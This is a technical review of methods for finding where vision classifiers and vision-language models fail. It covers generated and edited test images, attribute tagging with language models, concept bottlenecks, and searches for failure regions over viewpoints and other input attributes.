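These scores don't measure sensitivity as defined at the start, because the update uses only the sign of the slope. An attribute with a small effect moves as far in each step as one with a large effect. In the attack tests, η was 0.25/255 and the program took 200 steps, so no attribute could move more than about 0.2. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how consistently an attribute pushes the loss in one direction and how far it can move before it reaches 0 or 1.

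The ranking also omits the pixel changes. Against a glasses classifier, the attack succeeded on 33% of photos when it could change only the attributes and on 68% when it could also change the pixels, so about half of its successes seem to have depended on the pixel changes. Against an age classifier, they made almost no difference (91% and 90%).

### Changes described in words

*Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) uses a captioning model instead of a preset list to get candidate attributes.

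1. Generate pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", and measure how often the classifier fails.
2. Group the failures by wrong answer and visual similarity.
3. Caption the pictures in each group and combine the sentences that fit the group best.
4. Generate new pictures from that description and measure the failure rate again.
5. Shorten the description as far as possible while the failure rate stays high.

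The fourth step matters because the new pictures include ones that the classifier gets right.

For a standard ImageNet classifier, adding "it is on a flower" raised the share of flies mistaken for bees from 0.0014% to 0.72%, about 500 times as many. The multiple is so large because the starting rate was so small. The rate of all serious errors, in which none of the top three guesses was closely related to the right answer, rose from 0.48% to 4.11%.

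Wiles and colleagues also looked for 36 other confusions in real photos, downloading up to 100 from the web for each description. Six of the confusions occurred, all more often with the discovered description. For example, classifiers mistook 1.1% of robins for hummingbirds, but 10.3% of flying robins. The other 30 confusions never appeared, with or without the added description. This is only weak evidence that they don't happen, since 100 photos are too few to reveal most rare errors.

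*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) edits real photos instead of generating new ones. A captioning model describes the photo, and a language model changes one element of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the medium (a photo might become a painting). A filter removes edits that are too close in meaning to the class name. A diffusion model then redraws the photo to fit the new caption while keeping most of its layout.

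Editing photos from 15 ImageNet classes lowered the accuracy of the four models tested by 4.2 to 8.0 points. Redrawing the photos with the generator but without edits changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so redrawing alone doesn't explain the drop. To find attributes, Prabhu and colleagues cluster similar text edits and rank the clusters by how much they change the model's confidence. They found that one classifier's confidence in "dog sled" depended on the dogs' breed.

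### Generated pictures as search queries

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, use generated pictures only to find real ones. They look for objects that a vision-language model reports seeing when they aren't there. For each object, a language model writes 50 prompts for scenes that might mislead the target, without mentioning the object itself. The program then adjusts the input of a diffusion model to minimise

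−log P("yes") − log(1 − P_det(object))

P("yes") is the target's probability of answering yes when asked whether it can see the object, and P_det is a separate object detector's confidence that the object is present. Suppose the object is a leopard and the picture shows beads. If P("yes") is 0.9 and P_det is 0.05, the loss is 0.11 + 0.05 = 0.16. Drawing a leopard might raise these values to 0.99 and 0.95, but the loss would then be 0.01 + 3.00 = 3.01. The detector term therefore stops the program from just adding the object.

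Next, the program retrieves the 20 most similar web photos for each of the 50 pictures. It keeps the photos for which the target answers yes and the detector finds nothing. It then retrieves 50 neighbours of each, repeats the test and clusters the photos that pass. Across three models and 380 objects, this search and a simpler one that used only the written prompts found more than 19,000 clusters containing 950,000 photos. For the model PaliGemma, the optimised pictures led to 3,895 clusters and the written prompts to 1,892. One of the clusters from the optimised pictures consisted of beads that PaliGemma took for a leopard, possibly because some beads are called "leopard beads".

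A person then checked ten photos per object for PaliGemma. The object was visible in 5.2% of them, and 7.8% were ambiguous. That compares well with POPE, an established benchmark for the same kind of error. There, the object was visible in 25.5% of the photos for which the same model answered yes and POPE's label was no.

The final photos are real, so a strange-looking generated picture can't have caused the error. But the clusters contain only photos on which the model failed, so they don't show how often it fails on beads in general.

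### Whether the label still holds

An attack normally scores the altered picture against the original label. If the edit removed the object, the model's "error" may be the right answer. Searching for high loss makes this problem worse, because pictures with wrong labels usually have high loss.

Prabhu and colleagues asked 15 people to judge 50 edited photos, and the original label was still plausible for 95% of them. In one failure, from the class "space bar", the edit replaced a typewriter with a stapler. They argue that such cases are too rare to matter much, but the drops in accuracy are also small. One of their models, a ResNet-50, got 80% of the original photos right. If it failed on every photo whose label had become wrong, its accuracy would fall by 5% × 80 = 4 points, out of a total drop of 5.8. For the model with the smallest drop, wrong labels could account for the whole drop. This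 is the worst case, and the 5% comes from very few photos, but it leaves the size of the real effect uncertain.

The same problem affects very low failure rates. Wiles and colleagues inspected 2,000 pictures made from plain prompts and found that 3.95% didn't show the right class. In 1.45%, the object wasn't closely related to that class. One of their main findings is a failure rate of similar size, with the classifier mistaking 1.73% of crayfish in nets for chain-link fences. Longer prompts can cause more mistakes in the pictures. When they asked for a saltshaker with a slice of lemon on its side, one picture showed the lemon but no saltshaker.

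Recent systems add automatic checks. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) uses a language model to generate ten edits to a caption. It discards captions to which another language model assigns too low a probability, generates a picture from each remaining caption, and keeps the pictures in which a detector detects the labelled object. The edit that produces the highest loss stays in the caption for the next round. After three rounds, a caption can describe a dragonfly against a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny orbiting planets and perched on a teacup. The average accuracy of four classifiers was 77.0% after one round, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. Accuracy fell by no more than about one point on pictures generated without edits.

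That control rules out a general problem with generated pictures, but not missing objects. People checked 699 pictures and found 79 that the detector had passed even though the object was missing. That is between 13% and 16% of those it passed, depending on whether the reported 84% is the detector's recall or its precision (the paper calls it both). Five or six pictures per source photo survive each round of the ImageNet test. If one in seven lacks the object and the mistakes are independent, at least one of five will lack it 54% of the time. That picture is likely to have the highest loss, so the next round will build on a caption that the generator draws badly. This could account for some of the steep fall in accuracy.

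Sivakumar and colleagues also counted which edits were hardest for all six classifiers they used to select pictures. The most common was adding a hot-air balloon, which lowered the accuracy of three other models by 11.9 points compared with different edits of the same photos. This is good evidence that the weakness is widely shared, though a balloon may also take space from the object being classified.

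*VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) alters the image, the question or both, and looks for changed answers from vision-language models. A separate model is given the original input, its correct answer and the altered input, and decides whether that answer still holds before it sees and judges the tested model's output. Filters had already removed many unsuitable edits, but this model confirmed only 81.7% of the 148,314 apparent failures. In 14.8% the correct answer had changed, and most of the other unconfirmed cases were invalid inputs or correct answers worded differently. Human reviewers agreed with between 88.8% and 94.6% of the confirmed failures, depending on the task and the type of change.

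### Whether only one attribute changed

Even when the label is still correct, the edit may have changed more than its caption describes. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. If the model failed on the edited image, an engineer who trusted the caption would attribute the failure to the occupation.

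For generated pictures of lighthouses, Wiles and colleagues found that adding "It is on a small island at the horizon" to the description raised the share that the classifier mistook for submarines from 0.041% to 12.5%. On web photos the share rose from 0.38% to 2.68%, so the effect isn't limited to generated pictures. The added sentence changes the background but also makes the lighthouse much smaller, so the classifier may be reacting to the island, the size of the lighthouse, or both.

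To find out, an engineer needs pictures of all four combinations. The plain prompt probably gives mostly large lighthouses on the mainland. Suppose the two missing combinations gave the rates in italics.

| Mistaken for a submarine | Large lighthouse | Small lighthouse |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland | 0.04% | *11%* |
| Small island | *0.1%* | 12.5% |

Size would then explain nearly everything, as distance did for the cows. If both missing rates were instead close to zero, only the combination would be a problem.

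Duan and colleagues use the same design for changes to images and questions. They attribute a failure to the combination only if the target answers correctly after each change alone. In 83.5% of such failures where they could read the target's scores, the sum of the two separate effects was large enough to explain the failure. This matches Alavi's linear model, in which two misleading attributes cause an error only when they act together.

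A program can check some of this. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) marks the region that an edit should affect and requires enough change inside it and little outside. If the marked region is the background, an edit that shrinks a lighthouse should fail this test, because it changes pixels outside that region. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) instructs the editor to change nothing and maps any changes it makes. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) passes the original photos through the same image model as the edited ones, so that both sets have similar artefacts.

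To create the missing combinations, which none of these checks supplies, the engineer can cut the lighthouse out of a photo and paste it onto an island background at its original size, then paste a smaller copy onto the original background. People should also look at the small version to check whether they can recognise the lighthouse.

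## Attributes proposed in words

Before pasting a lighthouse onto an island, an engineer has to think of varying size and background. A language model can suggest dozens of such attributes, and another model can check every existing photo for them. These methods choose the descriptions first and then group the photos by them, whereas clustering methods form the groups first.

1. A language or vision-language model proposes attributes, such as "ground", and values for each, such as "grass" and "sand".
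2. A model tags every image with the values that apply.
3. A program computes the target model's accuracy for each tag or combination of tags.
4. It reports the slices on which accuracy falls far enough.

Each group has a description from the start. The group also includes the images that the target model gets right, so the model's accuracy is measured over the whole group.

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, give a reason for the reversal. Using photos of faces and birds whose attributes people had labelled, they found that two photos that share many attributes can lie far apart in an embedding, while close neighbours may share none. A cluster of neighbours may therefore have no good description.

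### Keywords from captions of mistakes

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, take their candidates from the target model's mistakes. Their method, Bias-to-Text, runs a captioning model on the misclassified images of one class and extracts up to 20 common keywords. It then scores each keyword *a* with CLIP:

score(*a*) = sim(*a*, wrong) − sim(*a*, correct)

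Here sim is the average similarity between the keyword's embedding and the embeddings of the images. A word such as "face" fits the correctly and incorrectly classified images equally well, so it scores about zero. These are some of the keywords for a classifier that detects blond hair and correctly classifies 86.0% of blond people.

| Keyword | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| man | 1.22 | 38.2% |
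| player | 0.42 | 27.8% |
| artist | 0.16 | 69.6% |
| face | 0.06 | 88.5% |
| actress | −1.28 | 83.3% |

The accuracy column is a better guide than the score. The classifier does worse on "player" than on "man", even though "player" has a much lower score. For waterbirds, Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between the score and a form of subgroup accuracy. But they computed that accuracy as an AUC from the same CLIP similarities used for the score, so the two numbers measure nearly the same thing.

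A keyword may also need interpreting. An ImageNet classifier failed on every wardrobe whose caption contained "cave". Wardrobes in poor households often stand in dark rooms, which the captioner mistook for caves. In another test, CLIP classified 30.0% of all ants correctly, but only 20.9% of those whose captions contained "flower" and 12.9% of those with "bee". The first drop suggests that CLIP associates flowers with bees. The second is harder to interpret, because the captioner is built on CLIP and may have repeated CLIP's mistake.

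The captioner failed altogether on chest X-rays, producing phrases such as "broken nose". Kim and colleagues conclude that such images need a specialised captioner.

### Sentences about what the mistakes lack

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) avoids captioning X-rays by retrieving sentences from existing radiology reports. The reports come from a different collection than the test images, so the method needs text about the same kind of image but not about the same patients.

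LADDER learns to translate the target model's embeddings into a space shared by images and text. For one class, it averages the translated embeddings of the images the target got right and subtracts the average for those the target got wrong. As in Domino's naming step, the subtraction removes what the two groups share. If the target recognises cows on grass better than cows on sand, LADDER retrieves sentences about grass. Bias-to-Text subtracts in the opposite order, so it would look for words such as "sand".

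A language model reads the 100 or 200 best-matching sentences and proposes attributes that the target model may rely on, with test sentences for each. The program scores every image by its similarity to the test sentences. If the error rate on the low-scoring images is at least 10% above the error rate for the whole class, those images form an error slice.

For a collapsed-lung classifier, the retrieved sentences mentioned chest tubes, and accuracy in LADDER's groups was about 98% with tubes and 31% without. The 31% is probably too low. Ghosh and colleagues also report accuracy on their worst group, collapsed lungs without tubes, and it is 60.3% with ordinary training. The difference may arise because LADDER's scores come from the classifier's own embeddings. If the classifier detects no sign of a collapsed lung in an image, the image will probably score low for "collapsed lung with chest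 tube" even if a tube is present, and the classifier's mistake will then be counted in the group "without".

Both teams used the discovered attributes to retrain their classifiers, and a model assigned the group labels that people would normally supply. The table gives accuracy in the worst group. The last column gives each study's best result from a method that uses human group labels.

| Study and task | Ordinary training | Groups from words | Groups from people |
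|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, blond hair | 47.7% | 90.4% | 90.0% |
| Kim and colleagues, birds | 62.6% | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, blond hair | 62.2% | 88.9% | 88.1% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, birds | 69.1% | 91.4% | 88.2% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, collapsed lung | 60.3% | 76.2% | 71.1% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, abnormal mammograms | 45.6% | 82.5% | 68.1% |

Attributes proposed in words did at least as well as human labels in every row, though the differences for blond hair are within the variation between runs. Kim and colleagues suspect errors in the human labels. LADDER also has the advantage of retraining the last layer separately for each proposed attribute and choosing among the versions for each new image.

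But drains, bird backgrounds and blond men are the standard examples in this field, and a language model's training data may include them. A less familiar test used only the records stored with mammograms. From these, the language model proposed that a cancer detector depended on age, and accuracy was 19.5 points higher for patients over 70 than for the rest. It also proposed the setting that determines whether high pixel values appear black or white, which, like age, would not appear in a caption. This setting made a difference of 10 points.

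### Combining tags

A single tag may be too broad, so PRIME runs a tagging model on every image and tests combinations of up to four tags within each class. It reports a combination as a failure mode if enough images have all its tags, accuracy on those images is far below accuracy on the whole class, and every tag is necessary. A tag is necessary if removing it from the combination raises accuracy by at least 10 points for a pair, 5 for a set of three and 2.5 for a set of four.

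For the cow photos, suppose PRIME requires at least 30 images and an accuracy drop of at least 30 points, the thresholds Rezaei and colleagues used in one run. "Distant" and "sand" both pass, with accuracies of 50% and 60%. PRIME rejects the combination of the two, because the model gets 50% of distant cows right with or without sand. But it still lists "sand" on its own, although distance explains the whole gap. PRIME can find "distant" only if the tagging model uses such a tag.

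In a test on 17 kinds of animal, an image classifier correctly identified 86.23% of apes but only 41.88% of those tagged "black", "hanging" and "branch". Accuracy was higher for any one or two of these tags than for all three. PRIME searched 88,400 images and found 132 such failure modes in under five minutes. When Rezaei and colleagues collected new images with the same tags, accuracy was again low. It was also lower on images generated from the failure descriptions than on images generated from descriptions of easy cases.

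The number of combinations grows quickly. With ten attributes of four values each, the slices of up to three attributes number

10 × 4 + 45 × 4² + 120 × 4³ = 40 + 720 + 7,680 = 8,440

Ten attributes form 45 pairs and 120 triples. If 5,000 images were spread evenly, each three-attribute slice would hold 5,000/64, or about 78. Including four-attribute slices would add 53,760 more, with about 20 images each.

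Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *HiBug2*, speed up the count by using the fact that a slice can only shrink when an attribute is added. If fewer than ten photos show snow, no combination that includes snow can reach ten either. In the example above, dropping that one value removes 613 of the 8,440 slices at once. The program builds three-attribute slices only from pairs that survived, which made it about 115 times as fast as testing every combination, and 510 times as fast for slices of four attributes. (For still larger searches, a program can use earlier results to decide which combinations to test next.)

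Accuracy offers no such shortcut, because it can rise or fall when an attribute is added.

### What HiBug2 found

Chen and colleagues found that an earlier system, HiBug, described mostly the main object and used overlapping values for the same attribute. Its tags for age included "young", "teens" and "12", so similar people ended up in different slices. Their system, HiBug2, prompts a language model for attributes of the object, the background and the whole image. Some prompts have the model compare pairs of images, and others have it list what would make the particular task hard, such as features that blur the boundary between two classes. The model fixes a list of values for each attribute before it tags the dataset. Tagging 10,000 images takes about half an hour with 50 concurrent requests, and the tags can be reused for every target model.

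On photos of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, HiBug2 found 1,086 error slices defined by three attributes for ResNet18, a small classifier. It found 499 for CLIP and 384 for BLIP, which are both vision-language models. An error slice here is a group of at least ten images on which the model's accuracy is at least 20 points below its average.

These counts overstate the number of separate problems, because one weakness can produce many slices. Chen and colleagues retrained ResNet18 on 20 photos of white teddy bears sitting. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 87.5% on that slice and from 84.0% to 86.2% on slices that shared one of its tags. Accuracy on unrelated error slices fell from 82.9% to 79.1%, so repairing one weakness can make others worse.

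As with UDIS, some small slices will look like failures by chance. ResNet18 was 78% accurate overall, and if its mistakes were random, about one in twenty ten-image slices would score at least 20 points lower. A drop that large would almost never happen by chance in a slice of 78 images, but real photos are spread very unevenly across slices.

Chen and colleagues also compared the worst tenth of the slices across models. The overlap averaged 86% for four object detectors, 73% for four models that locate body joints and 31% for the three bear classifiers. They infer that detectors fail because some scenes are inherently hard, whereas classifiers fail because of their training data. But shared training data could also explain the high overlaps, because three of the detectors were trained on the same public dataset, and the joint-locating models were four sizes of one design trained on the same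 images.

HiBug2 can also predict error slices that are missing from the test data, which clustering methods cannot do. One way is to replace one value in a known error slice with the alternative that CLIP rates most similar. Performance on slices predicted this way was lower by 7.6% for bears, 34.5% for body joints and 64.6% for object detection. On slices that a language model predicted directly, performance was 18.0% to 27.2% lower.

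To test repair, the team added training images from the worst slices and compared the result with adding the same number at random.

| Task | Original | Random images | HiBug | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bears (accuracy) | 78.0% | 81.7% | 83.2% | 83.9% |
| Body joints (average precision) | 82.2% | 82.9% | 83.1% | 83.9% |
| Objects (average precision) | 65.1% | 65.5% | 67.3% | 68.3% |

For bears, random images produced 3.7 of the 5.9 points gained, so most of the improvement came from having more data. For objects, random images hardly helped, and nearly all of the gain came from choosing images by slice.

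### When the tags are wrong

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the language model makes tagging errors, but argue that a few wrong tags do not change a slice's average. This holds for common attributes but can fail for rare ones. Suppose 50 of 5,000 photos show snow, and the target model gets 40% of those and 90% of the others right. The tagger correctly tags all 50 as snow but also tags 2% of the other photos as snow, which adds 99. Accuracy on the 149 tagged photos is then 73%. The gap from overall accuracy shrinks from 49.5 points to about 16, and the slice falls below HiBug2's threshold even though the tagger tagged about 98% of the photos correctly.

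The tagger can also hide errors that it shares with the target model, as CLIP can in UMO. If both miss small cows in the distance, "distant cow" will never appear as a slice.

### Hypotheses about single objects

If an object detector misses one of ten cows in a photo, marking the whole photo as an error links the miss to the attributes of all ten. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first posted as *SliceLens*) therefore evaluates each object or mistaken region separately. Its hypotheses can also describe relations that a list of tags expresses badly, such as one object hiding another.

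A language model writes some of the hypotheses from general knowledge, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and derives others from captions of regions in the dataset. A vision-language model then looks at each object and answers whether the hypothesis applies. The program converts its scores for the words "yes" and "no" into a match between 0 and 1:

match = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

If "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 0, the match is 0.88. Zhang and colleagues expect a real weakness to cause more errors as the match increases. They keep only objects with a match above 0.5, sort them, and slide a window along the list. They fit a line relating the match to the error in each window. They accept the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. This test is meant to reject hypotheses that the vision-language model hallucinated.

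The slope test looks too easy to pass, because a window may contain as few as five objects. If their matches are 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 and the detector misses only the last, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. A real weakness could also fail the test if the vision-language model gave every affected object nearly the same match, since there would be no trend. The team also tried a rank correlation, which must be at least 0.5 and statistically significant, and should be less sensitive to a single chance miss.

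Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, GESD, to evaluate GH-ESD. It uses just over 12,000 public photos of everyday scenes, streets and faces. Three researchers studied the errors of four object detectors and one segmentation model, which outlines objects pixel by pixel. They defined 42 slices, half for detection and half for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the slices. On the detection slices, 73% of GH-ESD's ten highest-ranked objects belonged to the right slice, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. Zhang and colleagues gave the earlier systems HiBug and HiBug2 a newer language model, so the comparison doesn't merely reflect progress in language models.

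GESD is easier than real use in one respect. The team replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers for every object outside the 42 slices, so methods don't have to pick out the slices from among unrelated errors. This also means that no method loses points for finding a real weakness the researchers overlooked.

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings of each object and its surroundings to cluster a detector's errors before describing them in words. A language model then generates questions about each error for a vision-language model and summarises the answers for the cluster. In one case, a car detector had reacted to three barrels, and the wider view showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar.

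### Words from medical reports

The chest X-ray study by Liu and colleagues also groups first, but it takes its names from the hospital's own documents. It joins the embeddings of images, reports and scan records and clusters them with Domino's method. For each word *t* it then computes

distinctiveness(*t*) = average weight of *t* in the error slice − average weight of *t* in correctly classified images of the same class

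A word gets a high weight when it is frequent in one document but rare in the others. As in Bias-to-Text, an image-text model then checks whether the word fits the error slice better than it fits the comparison images.

When the planted attribute was medical devices, the top words included "tube" and "line". When it was the side view, the top word was "lateral", and the share of correct images among the top ten was 91% using scan records alone, compared with 62% using images alone. This is unsurprising because the records state the view. When the planted cause was wrong labels on frontal X-rays, records alone reached only 36%, and the most distinctive word was "portable". Portable machines take frontal images, so the word led to the right group even though it describes a different attribute. Someone who didn't know this might have wrongly concluded that the machines caused the failures.

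### Whether the words describe the model's reasoning

*CB-SLICE* raises a more basic objection to these methods. A captioner or tagger describes the contents of an image, but the target model may have based its answer on something else. The captioner or tagger may also add its own biases. For one group of misclassified women, Bias-to-Text gave the keyword "native" and Domino gave "man", and *CB-SLICE* describes both as misleading explanations.

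Their alternative is a *concept bottleneck model*, which first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "medium size" or "water background", and computes its answer only from those predictions. One can therefore change a concept by hand and see how the answer changes. CB-SLICE gives concept *i* the score

*T*ᵢ = (1 − *c*) · KL(*y*₀ ‖ *y*) + *c* · KL(*y*₁ ‖ *y*)

where *c* is the model's probability that the concept is present, *y* is its original answer, and *y*₀ and *y*₁ are its answers with the concept switched off and on. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose the model gives "water background" a probability of 0.9 and "waterbird" 0.8. If switching the concept off lowers "waterbird" to 0.3 and switching it on raises it to 0.85, the score is 0.1 × 0.583 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.066.

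The program keeps the concepts with the highest average scores in each class and clusters the model's mistakes by those concepts. It favours groups whose members have the same true concepts and the same predicted ones. To name a group, it looks for concepts that, if changed, would move images out of the group. The score approaches zero as *c* approaches 0 or 1, so it can underrate a concept that the model confidently gets wrong.

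This table gives the share of planted images among each group's top ten, with all methods applied to the same concept bottleneck models.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 83% | 62% | 25% |
| Faces | 84% | 64% | 40% |
| Cats and dogs | 91% | 86% | 50% |
| Sums of two digits | 100% | 41% | 50% |

CB-SLICE's results are strong, but unlike the other methods, it used concept labels that included the planted attributes themselves, such as the bird's background, blond hair and the red colour of certain digits. Finding an attribute that nobody has labelled is much harder. CB-SLICE also clusters only mistakes, which alone raises its score if most mistakes come from planted slices.

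The concepts do reveal causes of error that a caption could not. In the digit test, one group consisted of sums in which the model had read a 3 as a 2, an error nobody had planted. In other groups, the model predicted every concept correctly but still gave the wrong answer because that combination of concepts was rare in training. An engineer would fix the first kind of error by adding more varied 3s to the training data, and the second by adding more examples of the rare combination.

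Most target models have no concept bottleneck, and an engineer who trains a new model with one for the analysis learns about that model, which may fail for different reasons. *CB-SLICE* argues that others also train special models to study failures, that the accuracy of concept bottleneck models is catching up, and that one can build a bottleneck on top of an existing network. The last option comes closest to explaining the original model, though it still replaces the part that makes the decision. An auditor who sees only a model's answers can't use it, and Liu and colleagues designed their method for that situation. LADDER is a compromise, since it describes the target's own embeddings but relies on an outside model to put them into words.

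Advocates of tags can also reply that a slice does not have to explain why the model fails. As with the cows on sand, the performance gap is real whatever its cause, provided the tags are correct. The objection is stronger when someone uses the tag to choose a repair.

Explaining a failure through concepts can also leave its cause uncertain. In one group, the model mistook land birds for waterbirds because it wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, and all the medium-sized birds beside lakes were. The model classified most land birds over water correctly, so the background alone did not determine its answer, but the lake may have caused the wrong size prediction. Pasting the same birds onto a land background at the same scale would show whether it did.

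## Failure regions in the space of inputs

Many attributes, such as distance and size, are numbers. If a program can set them, it can test the target model at chosen values and find the point where the model's answers change from right to wrong. An engineer can't locate that point from a tag such as "distant" or "medium size".

With two attributes, each input is a point on a plane whose axes are the attributes. A *failure region* is a connected set of points at which the target model fails. A slice is a set of points defined by conditions on the attributes, such as "farther than 30 metres and in dim light". Whether a failure region counts as a slice therefore depends on which attributes are available.

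Suppose a model that recognizes cows fails whenever the cow is about as bright as the ground behind it. Let *x* be the brightness of the coat and *y* that of the ground, each distributed uniformly and independently between 0 and 1, and suppose the model fails when |*x* − *y*| < 0.1. The failure region is a diagonal strip that covers 19% of the square. The model fails on 19% of dark cows and 19% of pale cows, and the rates are the same for dark and pale ground. No slice defined by only one of these attributes has a failure rate above 20%. Combining the two helps, since the model fails on 36% of dark cows on dark ground but only 2% of dark cows on pale ground. Describing the region exactly requires a new attribute, the contrast |*x* − *y*|, which turns the strip into a single slice where contrast is below 0.1.

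### Points, strips and blocks

The idea of failure regions comes from testing ordinary software. Several studies independently found that the inputs on which a program fails tend to lie close together. In 1996 Chan and colleagues described three patterns (scattered points, strips and blocks) and considered the last two more common. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs*, planted faults in six small numerical programs. In one program, the failing inputs formed a strip at 45 degrees. Another took four numbers, but only the second affected whether it failed, so a condition on that number described the whole failure region.

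Their method, Search for Boundary, starts from a single failing input and looks for the edge of its region.

1. Choose a direction and take steps of a fixed length until the program gives a right answer.
2. Turn back and halve the step.
3. Keep halving, moving outwards from each failing input and inwards from each passing one.
4. Repeat in other directions, then draw the tightest convex outline around the failing inputs found near the edge.

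Suppose the cow model fails at every distance beyond 23 metres. The search starts at 50 metres with a step of 40 metres towards the camera. It tests 10 metres (correct), 30 (incorrect), 20 (correct), 25 (incorrect), 22.5 (correct) and 23.75 (incorrect). After these six tests, the search has narrowed the edge to between 22.5 and 23.75 metres.

The outline is sound only if the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two failing points stays inside it. An outline around an L-shaped region would also enclose inputs that pass. The method also assumes there is only one region. If there were two, a long step could land in the second, and the outline would cover the passing inputs between them. Huang and colleagues suggest treating each region separately, but that requires a failing input from each.

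The choice of search directions also affects how much of a failure region the search recovers. In simulations with regions 100 times as long as they were wide, searching along fixed directions sometimes recovered the whole region and sometimes less than a tenth of it, depending on the region's angle. Choosing each new direction to differ from the earlier ones made the results depend much less on the angle.

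### Maps of what a network recognises

An image classifier takes too many pixel values for this approach, and a small change to them produces a slightly altered photo, never the same cow from another side. Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore moved the search to the settings of a renderer, a program that draws pictures of 3D models. They study the function

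*f*(*u*) = *C*(*R*(*S*, *u*))

where *S* is the 3D model of an object, *u* is the viewpoint, *R* draws the picture, and *C* is the network's score for the correct class. Unlike directions in a latent space, these axes have a known meaning before the search begins.

Varying the camera's horizontal and vertical angles around each object in steps of 3 degrees produced about 4,000 pictures per object. Mapping the results for 100 objects and four networks took 1.6 million tests.

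For one teapot, a small turn of the camera lowered the score of InceptionV3, a widely used classifier, from 100% to almost zero, although people in the lab recognised the teapot from every angle. The maps also showed "traps", Hamdi and Ghanem's term for patches of failure surrounded by viewpoints at which the network is confident. InceptionV3 had the clearest traps, especially on complicated shapes such as chairs. Someone who tested a few viewpoints around a trap would probably conclude that the viewpoints in between were safe.

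Some low-scoring regions appeared in several networks. When the researchers averaged the maps of ten cups across the networks, certain viewpoints still had low scores. They suspect that the shared training data, ImageNet, contains few photos of cups from those angles, which one could check by counting them.

Another method avoids drawing a full map by growing a box around a starting viewpoint. The scores inside the box should have a high average and a low variance. Requiring low variance excludes traps, which are small low-scoring regions inside a box whose average is high. A score of 1 on 95% of the box and 0 on the rest has the same average as a constant score of 0.95, but its variance is 0.0475 instead of zero.

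In the simplest version, with one axis and a box from *a* to *b*, the program minimises

−∫ₐᵇ *f*(*u*) d*u* + (λ/2)(*b* − *a*)²

The simple version moves the upper edge *b* of a box with lower edge *a* in proportion to *f*(*b*) − λ(*b* − *a*). The edge moves outwards as long as the score *f*(*b*) exceeds λ times the width of the box. With λ at 0.1, the value used in the experiments, a box with a perfect score stops growing at a width of 10 units, even if the score beyond it is still perfect. This explains why the simple version usually finds smaller regions than two other versions, which compare the box with a thin shell around it instead of penalising its size. Replacing *f* with 1 − *f* makes the simple version grow failure regions.

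With two or more axes, all three versions estimate the integral from the corners of the box alone. This takes little computation, but a trap inside the box goes unnoticed unless a corner happens to cross it, and the update rules don't check the variance. The method can therefore miss the kind of failure visible in the maps.

| Network | Error rate on ImageNet | Average box, as a share of the map |
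|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.45% | 8.87% |
| VGG-11 | 30.98% | 9.72% |
| ResNet50 | 23.85% | 16.79% |
| InceptionV3 | 22.55% | 7.92% |

InceptionV3 had the lowest error rate and the smallest boxes, so average accuracy is a poor guide to how far the camera can move before a network fails. ResNet50's lead is less certain, because the researchers kept only objects on which a ResNet's average score reached 0.1, and this may have favoured it.

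### Exploring without a full grid

With 20 values per axis, a full map takes 20² = 400 tests in two dimensions and 20⁶ = 64 million in six. At one second per test, the six-dimensional map would take about two years. Growing a box takes far fewer tests. A six-dimensional box has 64 corners, so the simplest version, which tests every corner at each step, would take 51,200 tests over the 800 steps used by Hamdi and Ghanem. However, this produces only one box around one starting point.

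Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021), in *DeepHyperion*, divide the space into cells and look for the worst input in each.

1. Place some starting inputs in the cells where they belong.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and slightly alter its input.
3. Find the cell of the altered input and measure how close the target model is to a mistake on it.
4. Keep the altered input if its cell is empty or if it is closer to a mistake than the cell's present occupant.

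The score of the correct class minus the highest other score measures how close a classifier is to a mistake. The program picks cells at random, so it doesn't spend all its time on the first weakness it finds.

People choose which input properties to use as axes. For handwritten digits, three of the researchers rated images for properties such as boldness, then looked for measurements that tracked the ratings. The number of bright pixels correlated with boldness (0.67), and the gaps between strokes correlated with discontinuity (0.90). No measurement tracked smoothness, so they dropped that property.

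Starting from images of the digit 5, DeepHyperion found mistakes in more than 100 cells of the map for every pair of axes. With rotation and boldness as axes, it found about 7,300 mistakes in an hour, compared with 111 for a method that perturbs pixels and 43 for one that looks for pairs of similar inputs with different outcomes. On that map, thin, left-leaning 5s appeared especially likely to cause errors.

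The failure rates in the map count images that the program made by altering others already close to failure, so the model may fail much less often on thin, left-leaning 5s written by people. Some of the failures in the map may also not be mistakes, because a bold 5 whose strokes close into a circle could pass for a 6 or a 9, as Zohdinasab and colleagues note.

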